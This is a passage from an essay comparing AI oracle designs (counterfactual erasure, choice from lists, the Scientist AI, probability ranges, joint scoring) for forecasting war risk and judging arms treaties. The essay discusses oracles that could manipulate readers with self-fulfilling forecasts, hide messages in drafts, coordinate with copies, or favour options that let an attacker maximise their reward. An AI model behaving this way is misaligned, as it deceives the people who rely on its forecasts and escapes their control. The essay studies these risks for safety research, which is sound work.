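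Gradient descent, the usual method, instead changes a system's parameters slightly in whatever direction would have reduced the error on the current example. Wei Dai pointed out that if a system sacrificed accuracy now for easier questions later, gradient descent should push it back toward accuracy. Ofer agreed that his own argument didn't apply to gradient descent, and Christiano said that most algorithms in use converge, at least roughly, on maximizing the reward within each episode.

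Evhub was less reassured, because a system that cares about the future in general may be simpler than one that cares only about the current episode, and training may find the simpler system first. In *Contest*, he had tried to remove the gain from cooperating across questions by subtracting the oracle's average loss on the other questions from its loss on the current one. But the subtracted term doesn't depend on the current answer, so it doesn't change the gradient, and training runs exactly as before. Evhub concluded that gradient descent doesn't distinguish between systems that care about one episode and systems that care about many.

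### Predictors with the same record

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes work out how far such systems could differ. They mainly consider an oracle trained on historical data, in which none of its forecasts affected an outcome. All the systems below could fit those data equally well.

| What the system has learned to do | What it may do once people read its forecasts |
|---|---|
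| Predict events while ignoring any effect of its forecasts | State the same forecast as before |
| Predict what will actually happen | Look for a forecast that comes true after publication |
| Maximise its accuracy over all future questions | Distort one forecast to get easier questions later |
| Make its past forecasts come true | Use a later answer to bring about an outcome it predicted earlier |
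| Choose as if its copies will choose alike | Give answers that make the copies' questions easier, expecting the same in return |

Rubi and Johannes consider the first system ideal, but they think training is unlikely to produce it by default and know of no way to make it more likely. They are more hopeful that training will produce a "myopic" system, one that considers only the current question, though they say nobody can yet guarantee this or check for it. Even a myopic system could behave like the last system in the table if it treats its own choice as evidence of what its copies will do.

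Erasures improve on historical data because a forecast that would come true only after publication will be wrong in an erased episode, so training corrects the second system in the table. But an oracle can make forecasts for an unread world and still take account of the people who read them. Rubi and Johannes compare this to someone asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person may choose an answer that will impress their friends, even though the question is about a fictional world.

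Rubi and Johannes also give a reason for optimism. Suppose that announcing an 80% chance of some event would make the chance 80%, and announcing 30% would make it 30%. A system that maximises its expected score would choose 80% over 30%, because the outcome is easier to predict (−0.16 against −0.21 under the squared error). A system that has only learned to report its honest estimate would not favour either. Rubi and Johannes think training may be more likely to produce the second system, because it is simpler. It skips the step of finding the highest-scoring answer, which during training is always the honest estimate.

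Armstrong has also described a version of the design with no reward function, after Christiano asked whether an oracle needed one. It is a sequence predictor, a system that reads a history h of past observations and forecasts the next. On every question it gives the best forecast on the assumption of an erasure:

o = 𝔼(F | h, E)

This is the same answer the reward was meant to produce. Leaving E out of the condition would give a forecast that comes true after publication, and the difference between the two forecasts shows how much publication could change events. For the company in the 26-company experiment that earns 6 when its forecast goes unread, the forecast would be 6 with E in the condition and 10.5 without it.

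Without a reward to pursue, a system has one less reason to manipulate anyone. But people would still have to train the predictor, and one that had learned something other than prediction could have the same track record.

### A thousand examples

Questions about war make the selection problem worse because they take years to resolve. With an erasure probability of 1 in 100, collecting 1,000 training examples takes 100,000 questions on average. If each episode lasts two years after an erasure, the total time depends on whether episodes can overlap.

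| How people ask | Time to collect 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| One question a day, with a two-year wait after each erasure | About 2,270 years |
| One group of 100 questions a day, with one draw per group and a two-year wait after each erasure | About 23 years |
| 100 questions a day with separate draws and no waiting | About 4.7 years |

The last arrangement looks feasible, but 100,000 questions is almost 19 times as many as the 5,335 Metaculus questions in the study. The examples would also come from the same few years of history. If those years pass without a nuclear war, every question about whether one will happen resolves "No", and the oracle learns little more from a thousand such results than from one.

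Even independent examples are weak evidence when disasters are rare. Suppose the oracle forecasts 1,000 unrelated disasters, each with a true probability of 2%. An oracle that always answers 1% gets a better total score than an honest one if fewer than 15 disasters happen, and the chance of that is about 10%. A system that halved every risk for its own reasons could therefore finish training with a better score than the honest one.

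The lottery over 50 treaty drafts needs far more data. A thousand matches between the draw and the oracle's choice would take 50,000 erasures and five million questions, and governments would have to adopt 50,000 treaties.

Christiano thinks the supply of examples is unlikely to be a fatal problem. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he suggests that a sophisticated learner could learn mostly from unlabelled data and would then need few labelled examples. An oracle could first read history and news, then practise on questions that resolve within a day, and then forecast the next two years.

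But then the training questions would differ from the ones people care about, and the guarantee of the late draw would no longer hold. The systems in the table are also hardest to tell apart on short questions. Nobody's reaction to a forecast changes tomorrow's rainfall, so a system that predicts what will actually happen gives the same answer as one that ignores its influence. Over two years, however, governments can rearm or negotiate in response to a forecast. A system that tries to make its past forecasts come true has no chance to do so overnight, but people may ask its successors hundreds of questions before a two-year forecast resolves.

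In *Contest*, Christiano also questioned whether training needs erasures. Developers normally collect data while people use earlier versions of a system, and then choose the parameters that would have predicted those data best. They score every candidate set of parameters on the same fixed record, so none gets credit for an outcome that its own forecast would have caused. Using every episode would reduce the number of questions from 100,000 to 1,000.

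An oracle trained this way settles on a forecast that is correct after publication. Suppose the risk of war is 10% if nobody reads a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers the risk by half a point because governments take precautions. The first forecast of 10% is followed by a risk of 5%. After retraining, the oracle forecasts 5%, governments take fewer precautions, and the risk rises to 7.5%. The forecasts converge on 6.7%. Christiano saw no obvious harm in such a fixed point. The forecast is accurate for its readers, but it no longer measures the risk they would face without their precautions.

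### Erasures inside a model

Koen Holtman's design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* still forecasts what would happen if nobody read the answer, but it doesn't erase any real answers. The system learns a model, L, of how the world responds to whatever text appears on a screen. A planning program then takes a version of L in which people always see a blank screen and picks the answer that best predicts what happens there. The system shows that answer to real people, and L learns from every episode.

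This also answers part of Christiano's objection. Programmers write the planner's goal themselves instead of hoping that training will produce it, so training only has to make L accurate. Holtman asks for "reasonable" learning, meaning that L eventually matches the real world closely enough for its purpose, for example by reaching a minimum score on a test.

The design assumes that L is only a model and has no aims of its own. If L is a large neural network, the question of what training selects also applies to L. A test score can't settle it, for the same reason that an oracle's score can't. Holtman himself writes, about a related design, that no technique can provably reduce the risk of such learning failures to zero, and he recommends several independent layers of protection.

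L must also predict how people react to a blank screen, which they never see in reality. Holtman notes that the real erasures in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design supply these examples. He suggests substituting episodes in which people received an answer to some other question that told them nothing about the current one. A forecast of the wheat harvest tells its readers no more about missiles than a blank screen would. This works for a government that rarely consults the oracle about security, but if the government asks about every crisis, the record may not contain any two-year period in which it heard nothing relevant.

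### When several oracles are running

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid people from putting an erased question to a second oracle. Rubi and Johannes point out that people could easily break this rule unintentionally by rephrasing the question or splitting it into parts. If a forecast of war between two countries were erased, a published forecast of their military budgets might reveal much of what the erased forecast said. The training example would then come from a world that the oracle's other answers had influenced. A strict ban would rule out most political questions for two years after each erasure, because so many of them bear on the risk of war.

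Oracles with different owners cause trouble even if nobody asks twice. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast, but expects people to read the other's.

The same thing could happen with forecasts of war. Suppose the risk is 2% if nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast of p leads governments to put missiles on alert, which makes the risk 1% + 0.8p. A single counterfactual oracle answers 2%. With two oracles and separate erasures, each forecast has to allow for the other:

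p₁ = 1% + 0.8p₂

p₂ = 1% + 0.8p₁

If one oracle starts at 2%, the other answers 2.6%, the first moves to 3.08%, and so on until both say 5%. An ordinary oracle would announce the same self-fulfilling number. Each oracle is right about a world without its own forecast, but with two of them, erasing the forecasts no longer prevents a self-fulfilling one.

One remedy is for all the owners to use the same random draw, so that they erase every forecast on the subject at once. Both oracles would then answer 2%. But rival companies and governments would have to coordinate their draws. If they kept separate draws and rewarded an oracle only when both forecasts were erased, the probability of a rewarded episode would drop from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and collecting 1,000 examples would take ten million questions.

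The oracle could instead predict a world in which it doesn't exist. In that world, people with an important question would probably build another oracle and ask it, and the new oracle would face the same problem. Rubi and Johannes conclude that only a world in which no oracle can exist avoids these loops entirely. Nobody knows how to train a system to predict such a world, because no random draw can produce examples of it. The forecasts might also be of little use to people in a world full of AI systems. Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the missing oracle with a simple one that gives fixed probabilities, which would keep the imagined world closer to the real one. A commenter proposed a world in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions.

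### Text from a later AI system

cousin_it won a prize for a flaw that also involves interaction between oracles, in which a chain of predictions carries a message back from a hostile AI system. A single prediction carries some of the same danger. If a hostile system controls a treaty conference's computers in two years' time, it can write the text itself, and an accurate oracle will predict what it writes. In 99 cases out of 100, people read that prediction today, and it might contain instructions that help the hostile system arrive sooner.

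A similar danger affects forecasts of numbers. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai warns that a hostile AI system or government might take over the source of the training signal. If the scorer will read a website in two years and someone else controls the website by then, the forecast that scores best is the number they will post. Wei Dai therefore objects to Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim that their designs are both safe and useful.

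In the contest discussion, Wei Dai pointed out that the hostile system would need an unusual motive. It would be putting in effort in a world where the erasure happened, for the benefit of a world where it didn't. This is rational under some theories of rational choice but not others. He also thought that oracles might still be the best option in some circumstances, depending on the probabilities, and cousin_it agreed with both points.

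Cousin_it had first suggested using only short-range oracles and never letting their ranges overlap. This requires worldwide coordination, and it protects people today only if people in the future follow the rule, even though longer ranges would give them more power. It also helps less if an AI safety project relies on oracles, because the predictions come from a world where the oracles are silent. In that world, the project lacks their help and a hostile system is more likely.

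The later remedy stops all oracles after an erasure for the period the prediction covers, and allows normal use the rest of the time. This breaks the chain because no other oracle is running in the world that each oracle predicts. A hostile system that arises within the two years can still send text back one step.

The pause also makes oracles unavailable much of the time when questions have long ranges. With an erasure probability of 1 in 100 and one question a day, people could use oracles for about 100 days on average before stopping for 730, so oracles would be available only 12% of the time. Lowering the erasure probability to 1 in 1,000 raises availability to 58%, but the oracle then gets only one training example every 4.7 years. The rule also excludes overlapping episodes, which were the quickest way to collect 1,000 examples. People would have to group their questions and wait about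 23 years, or ask them singly and wait more than 2,000 years.

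## What can an oracle be asked about risk instead?

People can write the treaty themselves and ask the oracle for something narrower, such as a forecast or a choice from a list. The oracle then has no text to slant, and the people who read its answer become responsible for lowering the risk.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a fault in an early-warning radar creates an 8% chance of an accidental missile launch in the coming year. If governments read a forecast of 5% or more, they repair the radar and the chance falls to 1%. If they read a lower number, they leave the radar alone.

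No published forecast can be right in this example. A forecast of 5% or more lowers the risk to 1%, and a forecast below 5% leaves it at 8%. Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome once people read it. A good warning is an extreme case, because people want it to prove wrong.

An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts would announce 5%, the lowest forecast that still prompts the repair. Its expected score under squared error is −0.0115, compared with −0.0148 for announcing 8%. But 5% isn't the risk with the repair or without it. A counterfactual oracle answers 8%, the risk if nobody reads the forecast.

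Governments need the oracle's risk forecast to decide whether the repair is worth its cost. The forecast is for the case where nobody reads the oracle's answer, but people can still act on what they find out for themselves. If engineers were likely to discover the fault anyway, the forecast risk would be lower and a warning would be less necessary.

For a treaty that governments have already agreed to sign, people could ask the oracle how likely each kind of failure is, such as one side refusing entry to inspectors or a parliament rejecting the text. In one entry in *Contest*, the oracle predicts how a citizens' assembly will vote on a law after months of hearings, and is scored by how close its prediction is to the actual count. If the oracle predicted that a parliament would reject the treaty by three votes, the negotiators could change the clause that was losing them support.

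In another entry, people give the oracle every Metaculus question that will resolve before some date, and it returns a probability for each. After an erasure, its score is the number of Metaculus points it would have earned by that date if it had entered those forecasts when people asked. Rothermich's treaty entry uses Metaculus forecasts to measure the danger, while this one uses the outcomes recorded on the site to score the oracle.

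This is one of the easiest entries to put into practice because people have already written the questions and agreed on how to resolve them. One erasure yields a score for hundreds of forecasts. The points are a weak part of the scheme because in 2019 users could earn them by copying the community median. Applying a proper scoring rule to the same questions would avoid that.

Once people have a warning, they can respond and ask again. In an entry about election debates, the oracle predicts the course of a debate, the candidate uses the prediction to prepare, and the oracle then predicts the debate again. The cycle stops when the candidate wins consistently or an erasure occurs. In the radar example, the first answer would be 8% and the second, after the repair, would be 1%.

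One thing that could make the warnings inaccurate is that people know when an answer is missing. If defence ministries go on alert whenever the oracle gives no answer, its forecasts will be too low, because they describe an unusually watchful world. One contestant's design for a delayed alarm avoids this, because an erasure changes nothing for people until the alarm would have gone off. The oracle picks a date, and people receive an alert on that date unless there is an erasure. They learn of an erasure only at the end of the episode, when they enter the date on which they wish they had received the alert. The oracle's penalty is the squared difference between the two dates.

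The squared penalty can lead the oracle to choose a date that is much too late. If the oracle assigns equal probability to month 6 and month 22 being the right date, it minimizes its expected penalty by choosing month 14, which is eight months too late if the right date is month 6.

The other difficulty is that successful warnings look like false alarms. An oracle might issue 100 warnings, each giving a 30% chance that an inspection will break down. If diplomats step in and cut the risk to 5%, people will see about five breakdowns and may conclude that the oracle exaggerates sixfold. Only the erased episodes show whether 30% was right, and there are very few of them. Armstrong and O'Rourke found a mismatch between forecasts and published outcomes with their 26 companies. In this setting, such a mismatch would reduce the trust that makes warnings work.

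### Choosing from a list

The low-bandwidth oracle picks from a human-written list, and people read its choice in every episode. Its safety comes from how little it can express. Choosing one of k drafts conveys log₂ k bits, and the length of the list also limits how much harm the choice can do. If a draft picked at random would lead to some disaster with probability r, the oracle's pick leads to it with probability at most k · r, because the probabilities for the k drafts add up to k · r and no single one can exceed that sum.

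| Drafts on the list | Bits in the choice | Highest possible risk if a random draft carries 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 5.6 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 100% |

With 1,000 drafts, one disastrous draft is enough to reach the last figure if the oracle picks it. People can also read three drafts far more carefully than a thousand. Leaving the answer blank is also an option, so three drafts give four possible answers, or exactly two bits.

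In an entry called "Evacuation!", the oracle names the neighbourhoods that people should evacuate before the next natural disaster, and its reward depends on the costs and benefits of evacuating them. The oracle may name any combination, so 100 neighbourhoods allow 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers. An answer can therefore carry 100 bits, which is enough for a short written message.

Splitting a long list between several oracles doesn't necessarily help. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers when people trust only messages of up to five bits. One oracle could supply the first five bits and another the other five. This is safe if people can check the first half and reward the first oracle before they ask for the second half. Otherwise the two oracles might each deliver half of a dangerous message. For a treaty, one oracle might choose among 32 types of agreement and another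 among 32 versions of that type, but nobody can test a type of agreement before choosing a version.

In one of Rothermich's entries in *Contest*, three counterfactual oracles draft international agreements. In a second round, a low-bandwidth oracle picks the draft most likely to achieve the stated goal. The oracle that wrote that draft gets a reward, and the low-bandwidth oracle's reward depends on the agreement's results or on an outside assessment. Rothermich suspected that he was using more oracles than the rules allowed.

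The two kinds of reward are incompatible. The low-bandwidth oracle can earn a reward for results only if governments adopt the treaty, so people have to read it. If the drafting oracle gets its reward in the same episode, it has both readers and a reason to influence them. If it gets a reward only after an erasure, governments never see the draft and there are no results to judge. The 1.6-bit limit doesn't help, because it applies to the choice between drafts, not to their contents.

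Having people write the drafts removes that problem. Rothermich made this change in a later version of his life-extension proposal, in which people commission several screenplays and the oracle only ranks them. He noted that this prevents the oracle from hiding messages in the text but may produce a less effective film.

People must still judge the oracle's choice. If it picks a company's shares, they can see how every company on the list performed and reward the oracle according to the rank of its pick. With treaties, however, they can see the results only of the one adopted. They can't compare a whole treaty with a randomly chosen alternative, as in the research-funding example, although two governments might try different hotline procedures on different stretches of a border.

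The recommendation can also change which answer is best. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle says anything. Suppose judges would give draft treaty A 60 points and draft treaty B 55 if the oracle stayed silent, and that a recommendation adds 5 points to A but 15 to B. The oracle then recommends B, because B would score 70 and A only 65. If the extra points reflect better compliance, B is the better treaty once the oracle has recommended it, but if the judges are merely deferring to the oracle, people end up with the worse treaty.

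A contestant raised a more serious objection to an entry in which the oracle picks the best course of action from a list written by humans. If one option would stop a hostile AI system and another would let that system win and set the oracle's reward to the maximum, the oracle will recommend the second. For the same reason, it would recommend a treaty clause that exposed the scoring computer to attack.

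This temptation grows with the highest reward the computer can record. Suppose draft A has an expected result of 70, while draft B has an expected result of 50 but some chance of an attack that sets the reward to its maximum. If the maximum is 100, the oracle prefers B only if the chance of an attack is above 40%. If the maximum is a million, a chance of about 1 in 50,000 is enough. Capping the reward close to the best genuine result is therefore a simple precaution.

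The best use of a low-bandwidth oracle in arms control may be to criticise a treaty that people have written. In William_S's prize-winning entry, people list possible lines of criticism of a plan for a safe AI system. The oracle picks one and people draw another at random. They spend a fixed time on both and reward the oracle if its pick proved more useful. For a treaty, the list might contain 40 suspected loopholes, such as a notice period that leaves time to hide warheads. The choice carries 5.3 bits, reviewers can finish in a month, and no government has to adopt anything. The judges might still reward a criticism that only seems important. An oracle with its own reasons to protect a loophole could also pick a different one, but the random draw would sometimes select the protected loophole.

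### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, an AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a predictor whose answers people can read in every episode. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the idea for general readers. The protection comes from consequence invariance, a property of the training. It requires that neither the finished predictor nor any step of its training depend on whether the effects of its predictions were good or bad by anyone's standards.

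Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the technical version. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, Dₙ, and tries to match

Pₙ(·) = P₀(·│Dₙ)

which is the set of probabilities that a reasoner with initial beliefs P₀ should hold after seeing the data. If governments adopt a treaty because of a forecast and peace follows, developers may not use that success to choose between versions of the predictor. They may add it to the data for a later round of training, as one more fact about the world.

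The data also need to record claims as statements that someone made. If a foreign minister claims that a treaty has made a region safer, the data record that the minister said so on that date, and the predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. This should keep the predictor from repeating what people say or picking up their aims in saying it.

To estimate a treaty's effect, people would ask the oracle for two probabilities of war, one if something outside the usual course of events put the treaty in place and one if something like that prevented it. Researchers write the first as P(war│do(treaty)), where "do" means that the treaty's adoption reveals nothing about relations between the governments. For the empty treaty that friendly governments tended to sign, the ordinary conditional forecasts were 1.6% with the treaty and 3.4% without it, but both "do" probabilities are 2.5%.

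The predictor would average over several accounts of how the world works. If it gave 30% weight to an account in which a different treaty cuts the risk from 2.5% to 2% and 70% to one in which that treaty does nothing, its estimates would be

P(war│do(treaty)) = 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 2.5% = 2.35%

P(war│do(no treaty)) = 2.5%

for an effect of 0.15 percentage points. With so few arms treaties in the record, the weights would depend heavily on the initial beliefs. A predictor that gave the first account 60% would report twice the effect from the same history.

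Nobody pays this predictor for reducing the risk, or even for what happens after its forecast, so it doesn't need erasures. But consequence invariance is a rule about training, and the trained system could still turn out to be dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, in three steps:

1. Serious harm of the kind they consider takes many coordinated errors, such as a long series of reassuring answers that fit together.
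2. Among all predictors that fit the data equally well, only a tiny share make errors of that kind.
3. Training has no signal that would lead it towards that share.

They prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C · R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of fit, before training favours some over others, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. To illustrate, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof assumes a limit on C, and the arguments that C and R are small are informal.

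The first step is harder to defend for a treaty, because governments might ask for only one estimate, and a single honest mistake in it could persuade them to sign a harmful agreement. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes from their safety argument, as well as deliberate misuse and whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard. They also leave to future work how several such predictors would interact, although rival governments would probably each have their own.

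A separate program, the guardrail, decides whether to release an answer. It compares the predicted odds of harm with and without the release, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the natural logarithm of the odds by more than a set amount. If publishing an estimate would raise the risk of war from 1% to 2%, the increase is about 0.7, so a limit of 0.5 would block it. But the guardrail relies on the same predictor, so it would miss any danger that the predictor missed.

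The predictor can also account for its own influence. Fornasiere and colleagues say that during training, developers would ask how likely an event would be if the system output a number q, for various values of q. They say that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately remains an open problem. If several values of q would be accurate once published, a program outside the predictor picks one by rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the least harmful value.

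If no announced value would come true, the program can pick one that comes close. In the radar example, announcing 5% leads to a risk of 1%, a gap of 4 points, while announcing 4.9% leads to a risk of 8%, a gap of 3.1 points. A program that minimised the gap would announce 4.9%, so nobody would repair the radar and the risk would be 8%.

### A range instead of a number

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to the counterfactual question itself, arguing that people who ask a question know they will read the answer. The assumption that nobody reads it is therefore false by the time it matters, and the answer describes a world its readers are not in.

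This complaint is fair for some readers. A neighbouring state that wants to know how much danger it faces after the radar warning needs the 1% figure, and 8% would mislead it. But the government that has to decide on the repair needs to know what will happen if it does nothing.

Heitzig accepts that answers influence events and tries to remove the oracle's choice of how to influence them. In Heitzig's example, a startup's success depends on the forecast its investors hear. A forecast of either 10% or 90% would become accurate once announced, so an oracle that has to name one number chooses the company's chance of success. The chance that a treaty survives might work the same way, since governments invest more in an agreement they expect to last.

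The proposed answer is a set of probabilities that a fixed rule determines. In the version that uses ranges, the oracle reports the smallest range that contains both the risk if it gives no answer and every risk that could result if readers acted on the range or any part of it. In the missile-alert example, where a published forecast of p makes the risk of war 1% + 0.8p, the range starts at 2%, the risk without an answer, and has to extend to 5%, where the forecast equals the risk it produces.

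The oracle therefore reports 2% to 5%. If governments respond to the midpoint, 3.5%, the risk becomes 3.8%, which lies within the range. Heitzig proves that under mild conditions, including that a higher forecast never lowers the risk, the range runs from the risk if the oracle gives no answer to the level the risk would reach after repeated announcements.

A warning breaks that condition, because a higher forecast of an accidental launch makes one less likely. The general rule still gives a range, which for the radar is 1% to 8%, even though no single forecast would come true. Cautious governments would act on the upper end and repair the radar, and the risk would then be 1%.

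However, that range is hard to use. It looks like uncertainty, although the oracle knows exactly what each response would lead to. Governments would learn much more from "8% without the repair and 1% with it". Ranges can also fail to rank treaties. If one draft has a range of 1% to 8% and another 2% to 5%, the second has a better worst case but a worse best case, and people have to decide which matters more.

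The rule also leaves people some discretion. In the startup example, the chance of success without an answer is 40%, and the smallest set lies between 10% and 40%. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling number runs from 10% to 90%. Heitzig calls the choice between the two a real modelling decision. Training would also be difficult, because the oracle must predict the response to many possible announcements, but people observe only the response to the one it makes.

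### Setting oracles against each other

Changing the score can also remove an oracle's incentive to make outcomes more predictable. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail even when forecasts are conditional on enough information to cut off their influence on the outcome. One of the paper's two remedies is to score the oracle by an unbiased estimate of how far its forecast is from the resulting probabilities.

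For a yes-or-no event, two independent trials would provide such an estimate. If q is the forecast and y₁ and y₂ are the outcomes (1 for yes, 0 for no), the product (q − y₁)(q − y₂) equals the squared gap on average, with no reward for predictability. This method doesn't work for a war between two particular states next year, because there is only one trial.

The fixed-total contest in *Joint Scoring Rules* removes the reward for predictability by subtraction, which requires only one outcome. With two oracles and an ordinary proper score s, the payments are

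S₁ = s(p₁) − s(p₂) and S₂ = s(p₂) − s(p₁)

where p₁ and p₂ are their forecasts for the draft that governments adopt. The proofs show that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those with a fixed total can lead to honest forecasts for the best option while governments always choose it.

Governments could divide 1,000 drafts into two groups, ask about each group, keep the better one and repeat until one draft is left. This takes about ten rounds and avoids the need for forecasts of every draft at once. To get honest forecasts for some rejected drafts too, they could occasionally choose at random. Unlike with a single expert, they could leave out any treaty they would never be willing to sign.

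The experimental evidence comes from a toy problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained alone learned to steer the user towards predictable actions. Their accuracy over all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user stopped benefiting from further training. With competitive scoring, both accuracy and the benefit to the user kept rising. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. Training the model to compete against a slightly different version of its own predictions removed the manipulation faster than training that ignored the effect of its forecasts on the user's choice.

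The proofs assume that all the oracles have the same information. Suppose two oracles know that draft A carries a 3% risk of war. Draft B carries a risk of either 1% or 4%, with equal probability, and only one oracle knows which. If the true figure is 4% and both are honest, the informed oracle forecasts 4% and the other 2.5%. Governments that believe the lower forecast adopt B, the more dangerous treaty. The informed oracle also has a stake in the decision again, because it outscores its rival by 0.000225 on average under B and by nothing under A.

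Averaging the two forecasts gives 3.25% for B, and governments correctly choose A. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that averaging works when two oracles are equally informed, but this example doesn't show that averaging always works when their information differs.

Vague options can also let a forecast influence the outcome. "Governments adopt draft A" leaves open how strictly they enforce it, and a gloomy forecast might make them enforce it less. More detailed options reduce that influence.

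### Which would lower the risk most?

| Design | What people could ask about a treaty | What the score or training rewards | Who reads the answer before scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | How likely is a breach if nobody reads this? | Accuracy after an erasure | Nobody |
| Choice from a list | Which suspected loophole is the worst? | Being more useful than a random pick | The reviewers |
| Scientist AI | How would adopting the treaty change the risk? | Fit to a fixed set of data | Nobody; later readers' reactions don't affect training |
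| Range of probabilities | What risks could follow from publishing an answer? | Accuracy of the forecasts behind the range | Everyone |
| Joint scoring | How likely is war under each draft? | Greater accuracy than a rival | The governments that choose |

Warnings look like the most useful of the five for a counterfactual oracle. They keep the full protection that erasure provides, and the remedy can come from people who know far more about the radar or the inspection regime than a scoring formula could express. Warnings can't cover a war that would destroy the scorer, and they don't help if governments ignore them.

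A low-bandwidth oracle that looks for loopholes would work well alongside a counterfactual oracle, because it can help improve a treaty before anyone signs it and people can judge its work within weeks. It lacks the protection of erasure, so its list of possible answers has to stay short. Asking it to choose between whole treaties is less promising, since nobody can observe how the rejected ones would have turned out.

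A working Scientist AI could do more than either, because it could estimate the effect of any draft, including drafts that no government ever adopts, and people could use those estimates while still negotiating. It would also require the most trust, because nobody could check most of its estimates and its safety argument doesn't cover honest errors.

Ranges and joint scoring are better seen as additions to a forecaster. A range is worth reporting when readers' reactions could push events in several directions, as with confidence in a new treaty. Joint scoring is useful when governments have promised to follow the forecasts. It would do little for a radar warning, where governments have only one repair to consider.
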